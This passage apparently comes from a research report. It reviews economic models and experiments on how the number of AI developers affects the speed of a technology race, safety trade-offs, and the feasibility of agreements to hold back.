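| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

In Tullock's contest, each player exerts less effort as the number of players grows, but total effort rises towards the value of the prize. Effort affects who wins but not when. If we also assume that the combined hazard rate is proportional to total effort, ten developers are 1.8 times as fast as two. If each developer's effort were fixed, ten would be five times as fast.

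This makes the loss of one developer out of ten matter even less. The remaining nine each work a little harder, so total effort falls only from 90 to about 89. If the average wait was one year, it grows by less than five days, compared with six weeks when effort was fixed.

So far we have taken the number of players as given. If anyone can enter, players keep joining as long as each player's net gain, V/n², covers the entry cost. With a prize of 100, an entry cost of 4 admits five players and an entry cost of 1 admits ten. If one of the five leaves, the net gain for each of the other four rises from 4 to 6.25, which is enough to attract a replacement. A departure may therefore cause no lasting delay if latent developers are able to step in.

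The same formulas can separate the effect of a larger prize from that of the developers it attracts. Suppose the entry cost stays at 4 and the prize rises from 100 to 400. The number of developers doubles from five to ten, and total effort rises from 80 to 360. If the number had stayed at five, the larger prize alone would have raised total effort to 320, so the extra developers account for only 40 of the increase of 280. When the prize stays at 100 and a lower entry cost raises the number of developers from five to ten, total effort increases by only 10.

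### When one firm can run several projects

In the models so far, each firm makes a single attempt, but in practice a large firm can run several teams at once. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, show that when firms can run several teams, the number of firms may have no effect on how much research takes place.

More firms do not always make an invention more likely. Suppose an invention is worth 100 to a firm if no other firm has it, and each project costs 6 and has a 20% chance of success. A firm gains from adding a project only if every other project fails. If another of its own projects succeeds, it already has the invention. If a rival's project succeeds, competition drives the price down to cost and neither firm earns anything. With five other projects under way, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so a sixth is worth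 100 × 0.2 × 0.33, or about 6.6, slightly more than its cost. A seventh would be worth only 5.2, less than its cost. The industry therefore runs six projects, and the chance of at least one success is 74% whether one firm runs all six, two firms run three each, or six firms run one each.

The result still holds if projects tend to succeed or fail together, but it depends on the assumption that a firm earns something only if it alone succeeds. If one of the successful firms, chosen at random, instead receives a patent worth 100, a new firm can profit by winning a patent that another firm would otherwise have received. Sixteen firms with one project each would then enter, and the chance of at least one success would rise to 97%. A single firm has no rival to take the patent from, so it would still run only six projects.

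The invariance also fails if firms can't run as many projects as they would like. If each has only enough specialists or equipment for one, every additional firm adds a project. Sah and Stiglitz also leave out any benefit from running projects in the same organisation, where one team can learn from another's mistakes. Their simple model doesn't include timing, so the result is about the chance of success, not when it happens, although they say the analysis can easily be extended.

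Even when the number of firms doesn't change the chance of success, it changes how many firms end up with the invention. If one firm runs all six projects, only that firm can have it. If six firms run one project each, there is a 39% chance that exactly one succeeds and a 34% chance that two or more do. Consumers benefit from lower prices when several firms succeed, but if the technology is dangerous, more firms have it from the start.

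### Competition and innovation in industry

The best-known evidence concerns how strongly firms compete, which is related to their number but not the same thing. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) compared competition in British industries from 1973 to 1994 with their firms' US patents. They weighted patents by how often later patents cited them, and measured competition with a version of the Lerner index, which compares prices with costs. Innovation followed an inverted U, highest at intermediate levels of competition.

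Their explanation depends on how close firms are in technology. Two equally advanced firms can escape fierce competition by innovating, so stronger competition encourages them to innovate. A laggard that catches up earns little profit if competition is fierce, so stronger competition discourages it from innovating. When competition is weak, firms are often equally advanced, and a little more competition increases innovation. When competition is already strong, one of two equal firms soon pulls ahead, so more industries consist of a leader and a laggard, and further competition reduces innovation overall. An earlier version of the work, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2002), also reported that the inverted U was steeper in industries where firms were closer in technology.

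Delbono and Lambertini (2022), in *Innovation and product market concentration*, point out that every industry in Aghion and colleagues' model has exactly two firms and that no others can enter. The inverted U therefore doesn't show how many developers would be ideal. Delbono and Lambertini also observe that patents understate research effort, because unsuccessful work produces none.

Some later studies come closer to measuring the effect of the number of competitors. Delbono and Lambertini describe one by Michael Peneder and Martin Woerter, who measured competition by the number of competitors each firm faced, using a large panel of Swiss firms between 1999 and 2008. They too found an inverted U between competition and research spending. Their method allowed for the possibility that research also affects the number of competitors, since a successful innovator may drive its rivals out of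 business. Another study, of 3,138 Italian firms from 2003 to 2012, found an inverted U in some industries, including computers, pharmaceuticals and shipbuilding. In others, research spending rose or fell steadily with competition, or was lowest at intermediate levels of competition.

Delbono and Lambertini show how such differences can arise in a version of Lee and Wilde's race. Their firms already sell the same product and compete to find a cheaper way of making it, so each additional firm reduces the winner's expected profit. If the invention greatly reduces costs, total research spending keeps rising with the number of firms. If it reduces costs only slightly, spending can peak at a small number of firms and then fall. In their example of this inverted U, the invention lowers the cost of production by 1% of the gap between the current cost and the highest price any customer would pay,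 and total spending peaks at three firms.

An invention can still arrive sooner when total spending falls. In that example, ten firms together spend about a third less than three do, but their combined hazard rate is almost 50% higher. Each firm's hazard rate rises only with the square root of its spending, so the same total spending produces a higher combined rate when more firms share it. Studies that measure research spending can therefore find an inverted U even where additional firms continue to bring the invention forward.

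### Programming contests

TopCoder's programming contests allow a more direct test, because many groups of different sizes work on the same problem. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) examined records from 2001 to 2007 for 645 problems in the company's elite division. TopCoder divided participants into online "rooms" of up to 20 and gave every room the same three problems and 75 minutes to solve them. Participants competed mainly with others in their own room. A correct program earned more points the sooner its author submitted it, so scores reflected speed as well as quality.

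The analysis compared rooms working on the same problem, using 9,661 observations. Nearly all the rooms had between 15 and 20 competitors. The numbers varied mainly because participants did not arrive in exact groups of 20 and some who had registered did not turn up. Those who stayed away did not know the problems or who else was in their room, so neither is likely to have influenced their decision. The analysis also controlled for the skill of the people in each room.

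Each additional competitor lowered a room's average score by about 4.6 points. The overall average was 283, so five more competitors would lower it by about 8%. The best score in the room fell by only 0.9 points per added competitor, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Boudreau and colleagues explain the difference by saying that people try less hard when they are less likely to win, but each extra person is another chance of an exceptionally good solution.

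The balance depended on the type of problem. About half the problems each drew on a single area, such as geometry, and had fairly standard solutions. Each extra competitor lowered the average score on these problems by 8.1 points and the best score by 5.5. The other problems combined several areas, so it was less clear how to approach them or who would win. An extra competitor lowered the average score on these by only 2.3 points and raised the best score by about 2.2. That gain is small, since problems were typically worth 250 to 1,000 points, but the difference between the two types was statistically significant.

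The date of a first success depends more on the best attempt than on the average one. On this evidence, more developers help most when nobody knows which approach will work. When the method is well understood and the remaining work is mostly routine, extra rivals may discourage people without adding useful ideas.

Having more competitors may not discourage the most skilled ones. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 2,775 people in 755 TopCoder contests with cash prizes, where the company randomly assigned participants to rooms. Most did worse against more competitors, but the most skilled did better. A middling competitor faces many others of similar ability, and each new one makes winning less likely. The favourite can usually win without much effort, and works a little harder to stay ahead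 in a larger field. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* reaches a similar conclusion in theory, correcting an earlier model in which every participant reduced its effort when more competitors joined.

Unlike developers racing to build a new technology, participants in the programming contest had 75 minutes, could not spend more money to go faster, and knew that each problem had a solution. Boudreau and colleagues report that in laboratory experiments on contests where losers also pay, players together often spend far more than the prize is worth. Competitors may therefore respond to rivals more strongly than the Tullock formula predicts.

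Rooms of 15 to 20 people also can't show the effect of adding a second or third competitor, where the arithmetic of first success predicts the largest change. The sequencing of the human genome is a well-known case of a new rival arriving. According to Doraszelski, the publicly funded Human Genome Project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after the company Celera Genomics challenged it in 1998, and greatly increased its pace in 1999. Celera had completed a draft by 2000. Competition from Celera probably did speed up the public project, but much faster sequencing machines became available in the same years and would have saved the project time even without a rival.

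## Do more rivals make developers less careful?

A developer can finish sooner by working harder or by skipping tests and other precautions. Economists and AI researchers have built several models of this trade-off between speed and safety, and their results differ on whether a third or a tenth rival makes it worse. One source of confusion is that extra rivals can make every developer less careful and still make a disaster less likely, or the reverse.

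### When only the winner's care matters

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the team that finishes first can cause a disaster, so carelessness among the losers does no harm. In the example at the start of the report, every team knew every other team's capability. The model also covers teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. The last case is plausible because a laboratory can know its staff and budget exactly without knowing how hard the problem is.

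Each team's capability is a random draw between 0 and µ, while safety runs from 0 to 1. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions can make up for any lack of skill. If µ is 5, it can make up for at most a fifth of the range. With enmity at 0.5, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
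|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that gives up a small amount of safety δ raises its chance of winning by δ/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it, where *e* is enmity and *s* is the safety level. The added risk of δ matters to the team only if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n with n teams. The gain and the added risk balance when s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. With µ at 5, teams gain so little from reducing safety that they don't do it, whether there are two or five of them.

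When teams know everyone's capability, the leader cuts corners only if the second team is less than 0.5 behind. A gap this small is more likely with more teams, so the risk rises from 10% with two teams to 22% with five.

When each team knows only its own capability and µ is 5, the risk falls from 3% to 1.3%, even though no team becomes more careful. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. It takes full precautions once its capability reaches 1.5 if there are two teams, or 3 if there are five. A team with a capability of 2 is therefore completely safe against one rival but runs a one in three risk of disaster against four.

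But the most capable team always wins, so a disaster can happen only if every team is below the threshold. The chance of that is (1.5/5)², or 9%, with two teams and (3/5)⁵, or about 8%, with five. When every team is below the threshold, the best of five tends to be nearer to it than the best of two, so its average risk of disaster is one in six instead of one in three. Multiplying the two figures gives an overall risk of 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. More teams make it more likely that the winner will be very capable, and very capable teams can be careful and still expect to win.

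In this example, five teams are safer than two only if µ is above about 3.8. The reversal also requires newcomers to be as capable, on average, as the existing teams. Weak newcomers would rarely win, so they would add little to the winner's capability. Rivals must also be unable to see how close they are, which is hard to arrange when firms sell their products and publish test scores.

### When anybody's mistake harms everyone

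In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) lets any developer cause the disaster. Every developer ends up with a product, and the products compete. Each developer chooses a level x, which is higher the fewer restrictions it puts on its technology. A higher x makes the product stronger, but a catastrophe follows if anybody's x reaches some unknown threshold, so the least restrained developer determines the danger for everybody. In one of Polborn's illustrations, x is the yield of an atomic bomb at a time when nobody knows how large an explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

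A developer that is more careful than its least careful rival lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all developers are therefore equally careful, even if some want to win much more than others.

Suppose N developers have settled on the same level, and one of them considers going 1% further. Its chance of winning would rise by α(N − 1)/N² percentage points, where α is the decisiveness of the competition. If α is 1, the gain is 0.25 points with two developers, 0.22 with three and 0.16 with five. The gain shrinks because a small advantage is less likely to change who wins when there are more rivals.

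Going further also lowers everyone's chance of survival. The survival elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which that chance falls when x rises by 1%. If it falls from 60% to 58.8%, for example, ε is 2. In a catastrophe the developer loses 1, the value it places on surviving, and also π/N, its expected share of a prize worth π. The level x is stable only if the expected gain does not exceed the expected loss, which requires:

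(N − 1)πα / (N(N + π)) ≤ ε

The larger the left side is, the harder it is to sustain restraint. With α at 1, its values are:

| Value of the prize (π) | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 5 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

For the small prize, catastrophe is most likely with two developers. A single developer would take no risk, because it has nobody to beat. Adding a second developer creates the danger, and each further one reduces it slightly. In Polborn's numerical example, where the risk rises in proportion to x, the chance of catastrophe in the best equilibrium is 2.3% with two developers and 1.5% with five.

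Polborn proves that two is the worst number of developers for any π up to 1 and considers this limit mild. A developer with π equal to 1 would accept even odds of the prize and catastrophe. The result fails above 1 because, by the same formula, a third developer then makes restraint harder. A fourth does so if π is above 5, and a fifth if it is above 11. At a π of 10, restraint is hardest with four developers and doesn't become as easy as with two until there are twelve.

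A π of 10 is hard to believe if the catastrophe is human extinction. A developer with that π would accept a 10-in-11 chance of extinction for a 1-in-11 chance of winning. But Polborn also applies the model to lesser catastrophes, such as AI rapidly replacing most traditional jobs. The owners of a successful AI firm might well gain ten times as much from winning as they would lose from that. The claim that two rivals are the worst case is therefore most convincing for the disasters developers fear most.

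The claim also covers only the best equilibrium. With two or more developers, complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because a developer gains nothing by being the only careful one. Polborn assumes that developers are likely to settle on the best equilibrium.

Finally, the comparison keeps the most reckless developer the same as the number of developers grows, but the developer with the highest π alone determines which levels are stable. Suppose a newcomer with a π of 0.5 joins two developers with a π of 0.1. The left side rises from 0.024 to 0.095, and in the numerical example the chance of catastrophe rises from 2.3% to 8.7%. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them is like this newcomer. Polborn's result therefore shows only that extra rivals need not make matters worse if they are no more reckless than the existing ones.

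### What a developer has to lose

In the bottom row of Polborn's table, all a developer loses in a catastrophe is its chance of the prize. That chance shrinks from a half to a tenth as the number of developers grows from two to ten, so each has less to lose and becomes more reckless. When the prize is small, most of the loss is the developer's own survival, which is worth the same to it however many rivals it has. Much of the disagreement between the models comes from differences in what a developer stands to lose.

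*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profits. Each firm improves its technology until it decides to stop permanently. Each further step raises the firm's future profits by some percentage but may trigger a disaster that ends both firms' profits. For example, a firm continues if a month's work would raise its future profits by 3% and has a 2% chance of ending them.

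When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, the technology advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it, and no further than a firm would take it if its rival stayed at its present level. Fudenberg and Koh say that their argument for the upper limit also works with more than two firms, but the limit itself may be higher when there are more of them. If firms divide a market according to how good their technology is, a firm with half the market can at most double its share, while a firm with a tenth could increase its share up to tenfold. The same improvement then offers a larger percentage gain in a crowded market, which gives firms a reason to continue for longer.

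In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that sees a rival close behind takes more risk. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms learn whether a rival has stopped. If they find out slowly enough, both may keep going until the disaster happens, because stopping first does little to make the other stop. Secrecy about capabilities can therefore make a race safer, while secrecy about whether work continues can make it more dangerous.

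*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race in which laboratories could lose their stake in the industry. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Slowing down gives safety research more time to reduce the hazard. A laboratory slows down until one more month of delay would reduce the hazard by less than a threshold that Gan calls its hurdle, so a higher hurdle makes the race faster.

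With N laboratories, the hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)v. Here r is the monthly discount rate, which measures what a laboratory loses by waiting. Gan multiplies r by N because each laboratory counts only its own share, one Nth, of the hazard its speed creates. The second term comes from the contest between laboratories, where κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning and v is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With r at 0.25% and κ at 0.075, the hurdle is 5.0% a month for two laboratories, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four.

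In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. A fifth makes no difference, because four laboratories already spend as much on capability research as the model allows. These figures illustrate how the model works and are not estimates of the real risk. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the parameter κ so that three laboratories would race at the speed in that scenario. The model's only results here are therefore the changes in risk when there are more or fewer than three laboratories.

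Those differences also depend on the assumption that, for any given speed, the total hazard is the same however many laboratories there are, so each laboratory's project becomes less dangerous when another one enters. Gan also tries the alternative, in which each project has a fixed hazard. The hurdle then peaks at three laboratories and falls to about 7.5% with five. Laboratories become slightly more careful after the third, but the total risk still rises with every laboratory up to the fifth because there are more of them to cause a catastrophe. By contrast, when teams knew only their own capability in the earlier model, each team became less careful as rivals joined, but the winner was less likely to cause a disaster.

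### Who supplies the newcomer's resources

In Gan's model, a new laboratory brings its own computing power. In practice, it may hire engineers and buy chips that existing laboratories would otherwise have used. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety reduces the chance of "doom" but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same total resources in this model, they spend a larger share of them on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and, once it arrives, is more likely to end in doom.

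This is the opposite of Polborn's earlier result for small prizes, although he is an author of both papers. The earlier model has no budget, so a new developer takes no resources from the others, and the only disadvantage of restrictions on a technology is that they make its developer somewhat less competitive. In the later model, the industry has a limited budget, and a firm can move faster only by giving up safety. The later result is more relevant when rivals compete for a small pool of specialists or equipment, and less so when each newcomer attracts new money to the field.

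The later model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. If there are more firms than that, they still race, even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda, who teaches at the University of Chicago's public policy school, explains in the school's account of the work (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

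Firms can keep racing even when they all expect to lose by it. Suppose three firms race for a prize worth 60 to the winner, with a 40% chance of a catastrophe that costs each of them 100. Each firm expects to gain 12 from the prize and lose 40 from the catastrophe, a net loss of 28. If a firm that left would lower the risk only to 35%, it would expect to lose 35, so it stays in, although all three would be better off if nobody raced. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) starts from a similar puzzle. Under standard investment theory, extreme uncertainty is a reason to wait, yet the United States and China are accelerating.

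When each firm has more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on the chance of doom also depends on the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, they may spend enough of the extra resources on safety to reduce the chance of doom, but when there are many, the chance rises. A limit on computing power could therefore make a race between two or three firms more dangerous, even if it would help in a crowded industry.

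Adding a cautious developer can also make the race safer. According to UChicago Harris, a government project that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to take more care. In Polborn's earlier model, a newcomer's restraint would not have this effect by itself, because the most reckless developer sets the level of safety for all.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms release AI too early when being first brings a large advantage, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But rivals can also make a firm wait, because it can learn from their experiments without paying for them. A firm that expects others to discover the dangers has a reason to let them go first, as long as it can still enter the market afterwards.

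### Closeness, decisiveness and enmity

In most of these models, changing the kind of race can alter the risk as much as changing the number of developers. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with µ at 5 and public information, two teams with an enmity of 1 run a 19% risk of disaster, while five teams with an enmity of 0.5 run a 22% risk, so halving the enmity almost offsets adding three teams.

Decisiveness (α) has an even larger effect in Polborn's model. With π at 0.1, each developer cares ten times as much about surviving as about winning. If α is 3, the chance of catastrophe is about 7% with two developers and 4% to 5% with five. If α rises to 30, so that a slightly stronger product nearly always wins, the chances rise to 42% and 32%. If α is high enough, the only equilibrium is for developers to be completely reckless.

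Gan finds a similar effect among three laboratories. Halving the contest's sensitivity to a lead lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, slightly below the figure for two laboratories in the original contest. Doubling the sensitivity raises the chance to 81%. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager likewise find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

Gan's laboratories start from the same position and Polborn's developers differ only in how much they value winning, so neither model shows how the gap between a leader and a laggard affects how careful they are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models that gap, but with only two states. A moderately hostile laggard waits until it catches up before using a risky technology, so the number of users can rise from one to two because the gap has closed. Someone who counted only users would then blame the additional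 user for a danger that began when the gap narrowed.

None of these models measures how strongly real developers respond to such incentives. All of them assume that developers know the risks well enough to calculate the best response to their rivals. A developer that is too optimistic about its own safety would take too many risks even without a rival, so competition would explain only part of its carelessness.

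### Evidence from structural biology

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, in *Race to the Bottom* (2025), looked for a trade-off between speed and quality among scientists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Scientists deposit structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records objective measures of each one's quality. Researchers can therefore compare hurried work with careful work in a way few other fields allow.

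Protein structures that looked more important in advance attracted more competition, and scientists completed them faster but at lower quality. This pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them less concerned with publishing first. That suggests the race for credit was at least partly responsible, even if important proteins are also harder to work on.

The study is good evidence that competition can reduce care outside a mathematical model. It does not isolate the effect of the number of rivals, because more important structures both attract more teams and offer a larger prize. A team might rush such a project even if it had only one competitor. The stakes also differed from those in the safety models. A poor structure can mislead other scientists, but they can correct it later, and the team that rushed does not risk its own survival.

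### Experiments with people and language models

Fernández Domingos and Han tested the trade-off directly by asking 338 people in 172 pairs to play companies in a race. Each race lasted at least five rounds, after which every further round had a one in five chance of being the last. The player who had advanced furthest won a prize of 100 points, and tied players shared it. Unsafe moves brought faster progress and more points in each round, but a winner who had made them could lose all their earnings. The chance of this setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

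The preregistered hypotheses were that people would play more safely with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. But unsafe moves were about equally common at both maximums, and a separate test of participants' willingness to gamble did not predict who would make them.

The exploratory analysis instead linked unsafe moves to the opponent's last move and, less reliably, to falling behind. In one regression that also included the player's own last move and position, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. This could mean carelessness spreads between developers. But the link was weaker in the preregistered type of regression, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout (p = 0.057). So some of the apparent reaction may come from pairs in which both players were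 reckless from the start.

The study never varied the number of rivals. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment did not reproduce the shared catastrophe that Polborn and Gan's results depend on.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, varied the number of players but used language models instead of people. They repeated the two-player game and added races with three, four and five players. In the larger races, the frequency of unsafe moves did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed between models. The main set of these races consisted of 180 games, in which OpenAI models made 6,120 decisions. Pham and colleagues describe the results as exploratory.

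Even a steady trend would have been hard to interpret, because adding a player changed the points each player could earn as well as the amount of competition. The larger games used a different scoring rule from the two-player game, so the results are not directly comparable. Under that rule, players divide a fixed benefit. If everyone plays safely, each earns a third of a point per round with three players but loses a fifth of a point with five.

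The models' choices also depended strongly on how the prompt described the company's executive. With no such description, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, made unsafe moves 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the prompt described an executive who liked large gambles, it made unsafe moves 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. So even this one model was not consistently less careful when it was behind.

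It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time. Larger models may do better, but a model's unsafe move may not be a deliberate response to its rivals.

In the two-player game, the average share of unsafe moves over the first five rounds ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Human participants averaged 56%. Players differed so much that replacing one rival with another could easily matter more than adding one, as it does in Polborn's model when the newcomer is the most reckless.

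## Does agreeing to hold back get harder as developers multiply?

Developers that would all be safer if everyone slowed down could agree to do so. If they faced this choice only once, the agreement would do little, because each would do better by breaking it. But rivals that face each other year after year can punish a breach later. Economists have mostly studied the threat of such punishment in collusion, where firms keep prices high by not undercutting one another. Collusion harms customers, but laboratories that promise to hold back on a dangerous technology have much the same trouble keeping their word.

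### How patient must each developer be?

Suppose n equal rivals share a prize of V in every period as long as all of them hold back. Any of them can break the agreement and take the whole of V once, but the others then compete without restraint forever and nobody earns anything more. Let δ be the value today of a dollar received next period. A rival that holds back expects V/n now, δV/n next period, δ²V/n in the one after, and so on, which adds up to V/(n(1 − δ)). Holding back is at least as good as breaking the agreement if:

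V/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ V, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

For an agreement to last, each rival must value the next period at least 0.5 times as much as the present one if there are two rivals, 0.8 times if there are five and 0.9 times if there are ten. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) explains that a member of a larger group has a smaller share to lose by breaking the agreement and can take more from the others.

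A firm's market share can matter more than its number of rivals. Ivaldi and colleagues show that when two firms have unequal shares, the smaller firm holds back only if δ, the weight it gives future profits, is at least 1 − s, where s is its share. A firm with a tenth of the market is therefore as tempted to cheat when one rival holds the rest as when nine rivals each hold a tenth.

Latent developers also make restraint harder. If an outsider may enter and wipe out profits for a period, the existing firms have less to lose if restraint breaks down. In Ivaldi and colleagues' example, a probability µ of entry in each period raises the patience threshold for two firms to 1/(2 − µ). If µ is 50%, two firms need as much patience as three would without the threat of entry.

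Adding developers has less effect when a cheat can't take the whole prize. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, consider firms that cheat by producing more than they agreed, which lowers the price for everyone, including the cheat. The threshold then rises from 0.53 with two firms to 0.67 with six, compared with 0.50 to 0.83 when the cheat takes the whole prize.

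All these thresholds assume that the others notice a breach, that they can punish it, and that no single breach ends the game.

### When one breach ends the game

In a winner-take-all race, the last assumption fails. A developer that secretly resumes work and finishes first has no reason to fear what its rivals will do next year, because the race is over.

To add this to the formula, suppose a developer that breaks the agreement has a chance q of winning outright before the others react, after which it keeps the whole prize in every later period. Holding back is now worthwhile only if δ ≥ (1 − 1/n)/(1 − q). If q is 15%, the threshold is 0.59 for two developers and 0.94 for five. Ten developers can't sustain the agreement however patient they are, because each would rather have a 15% chance of the whole prize forever than a guaranteed tenth of it. In general, restraint is impossible once q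 reaches 1/n, so even two developers can't rely on the threat of punishment if a breach is more likely than not to win the race.

Developers may still hold back if they fear the technology itself. As in the stag hunt described earlier, a developer that expects to lose control of what it builds gains little by finishing first.

A milder form of the problem arises when rivals compete rarely and for large stakes. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of the US government, which bought vaccines in bulk to undermine collusion among suppliers. Suppliers then had more to gain from undercutting their rivals on each contract, and had to wait longer for a chance to retaliate. A technology that advances by a few big breakthroughs gives its developers similar incentives.

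### Experiments on group size

Rivals may fail to reach an agreement even when the thresholds imply that it could last. In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) ran experimental markets in which two to five firms chose how much to produce. Some pairs colluded. Groups of three tended to produce the Nash equilibrium amount, and groups of four or five never colluded.

In *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (2018), Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr combined earlier results with two new experiments on 368 people. They found that collusion without an explicit agreement weakened as the number of firms rose from two to three, and again from three to four. Long practice does not seem to make collusion easy for larger groups. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 periods, two-firm markets slowly became more collusive, but no four-firm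 market became permanently collusive.

*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews earlier experiments of this kind, which also found more collusion in smaller markets. In one, pairs colluded more often than groups of three without communication, although the difference was not significant among participants who were managers. Larger groups may collude less because each member has more to gain by cheating, or because coordination is harder in itself. An experiment that changes only the number of firms can't distinguish between these explanations.

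Talking helps a great deal. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, studied 168 students in groups of two, four, six or eight sellers. In each round, 300 customers bought from whoever charged least, at any price up to 100. Production cost nothing, so the cheapest seller took the whole market and the others earned nothing. In the main experiment, groups first played 29 rounds in silence. They then played 24 more in which they could exchange typed messages for a minute before setting prices. The average selling prices, leaving out the first five rounds, were:

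| Sellers | Without talking | With talking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Prices fell as groups grew, whether or not the sellers could talk. But eight sellers who could talk kept prices slightly higher than two who couldn't. With only six groups of each size, the differences among the talking groups are uncertain. The overall decline was statistically significant, but only groups of two and eight differed significantly from each other.

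The simple threshold predicted these results poorly. After the 20th round of each phase, the game had a 5/6 chance of continuing after each round, which corresponds to δ in the formula. At that value, the formula implies that six sellers can just sustain the top price but eight cannot. Yet four sellers who did not talk competed away almost all their profits, while eight who did talk kept more than half of the maximum profit.

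The benefits of talking also lasted after it stopped. Four-seller groups that talked in the first phase kept an average price of 67 in the second, when they could no longer talk, compared with 6 in groups that had not yet talked. But once an agreement broke and the price fell, even groups that were free to talk rarely got back to the top price.

In the later experiment by Fonseca and colleagues, 180 people chose quantities instead of prices, so cheating reduced the others' profits without wiping them out. When participants could talk, groups of two, four and six all came close to the most profitable output, and the number of firms made no significant difference. The contrast with the price experiment suggests that the number of firms matters most when one firm's cheating wipes out the others' profits, which is closer to a winner-take-all race.

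The kind of information firms exchange also matters. Freitag, Roux and Thöni (2020) found that prices rose only slightly when firms exchanged verifiable facts about what they had done ("hard" information), but substantially when they exchanged "soft" information, such as unverifiable promises about the future. Promises may have worked so well because breaking them cost the other firms only part of their profits.

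Evidence on numbers from outside the laboratory is less clear. *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies, Olczak and Coles, 2007) found that the European Commission, in its merger decisions, saw a risk of collusion without explicit agreement mainly in markets with two firms of similar size, but this is evidence of what the regulator believed rather than how firms behaved. Detected cartels often have many members, but Fonseca and Normann point out that they are a biased sample, since firms that can keep prices high without talking have little reason to risk forming a cartel. Similarly, a treaty with many members does not show that large groups find restraint easy, because two rivals that trust each other may never write one.

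Participants in the price experiment had two advantages that developers of a secret technology lack. Everyone saw all the prices after each round, and nobody could drive a rival out of the game for good.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Developers may fail to hold back even if none of them is selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Each can act alone, and each judges independently whether the act would do more good than harm. If the act is harmful, a single member who misjudges it can cause the harm.

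If each member of a group of n has a probability p of wrongly judging an act worthwhile, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5%, that chance is 23% for five members and 64% for twenty. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859, something many other people could have done earlier. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

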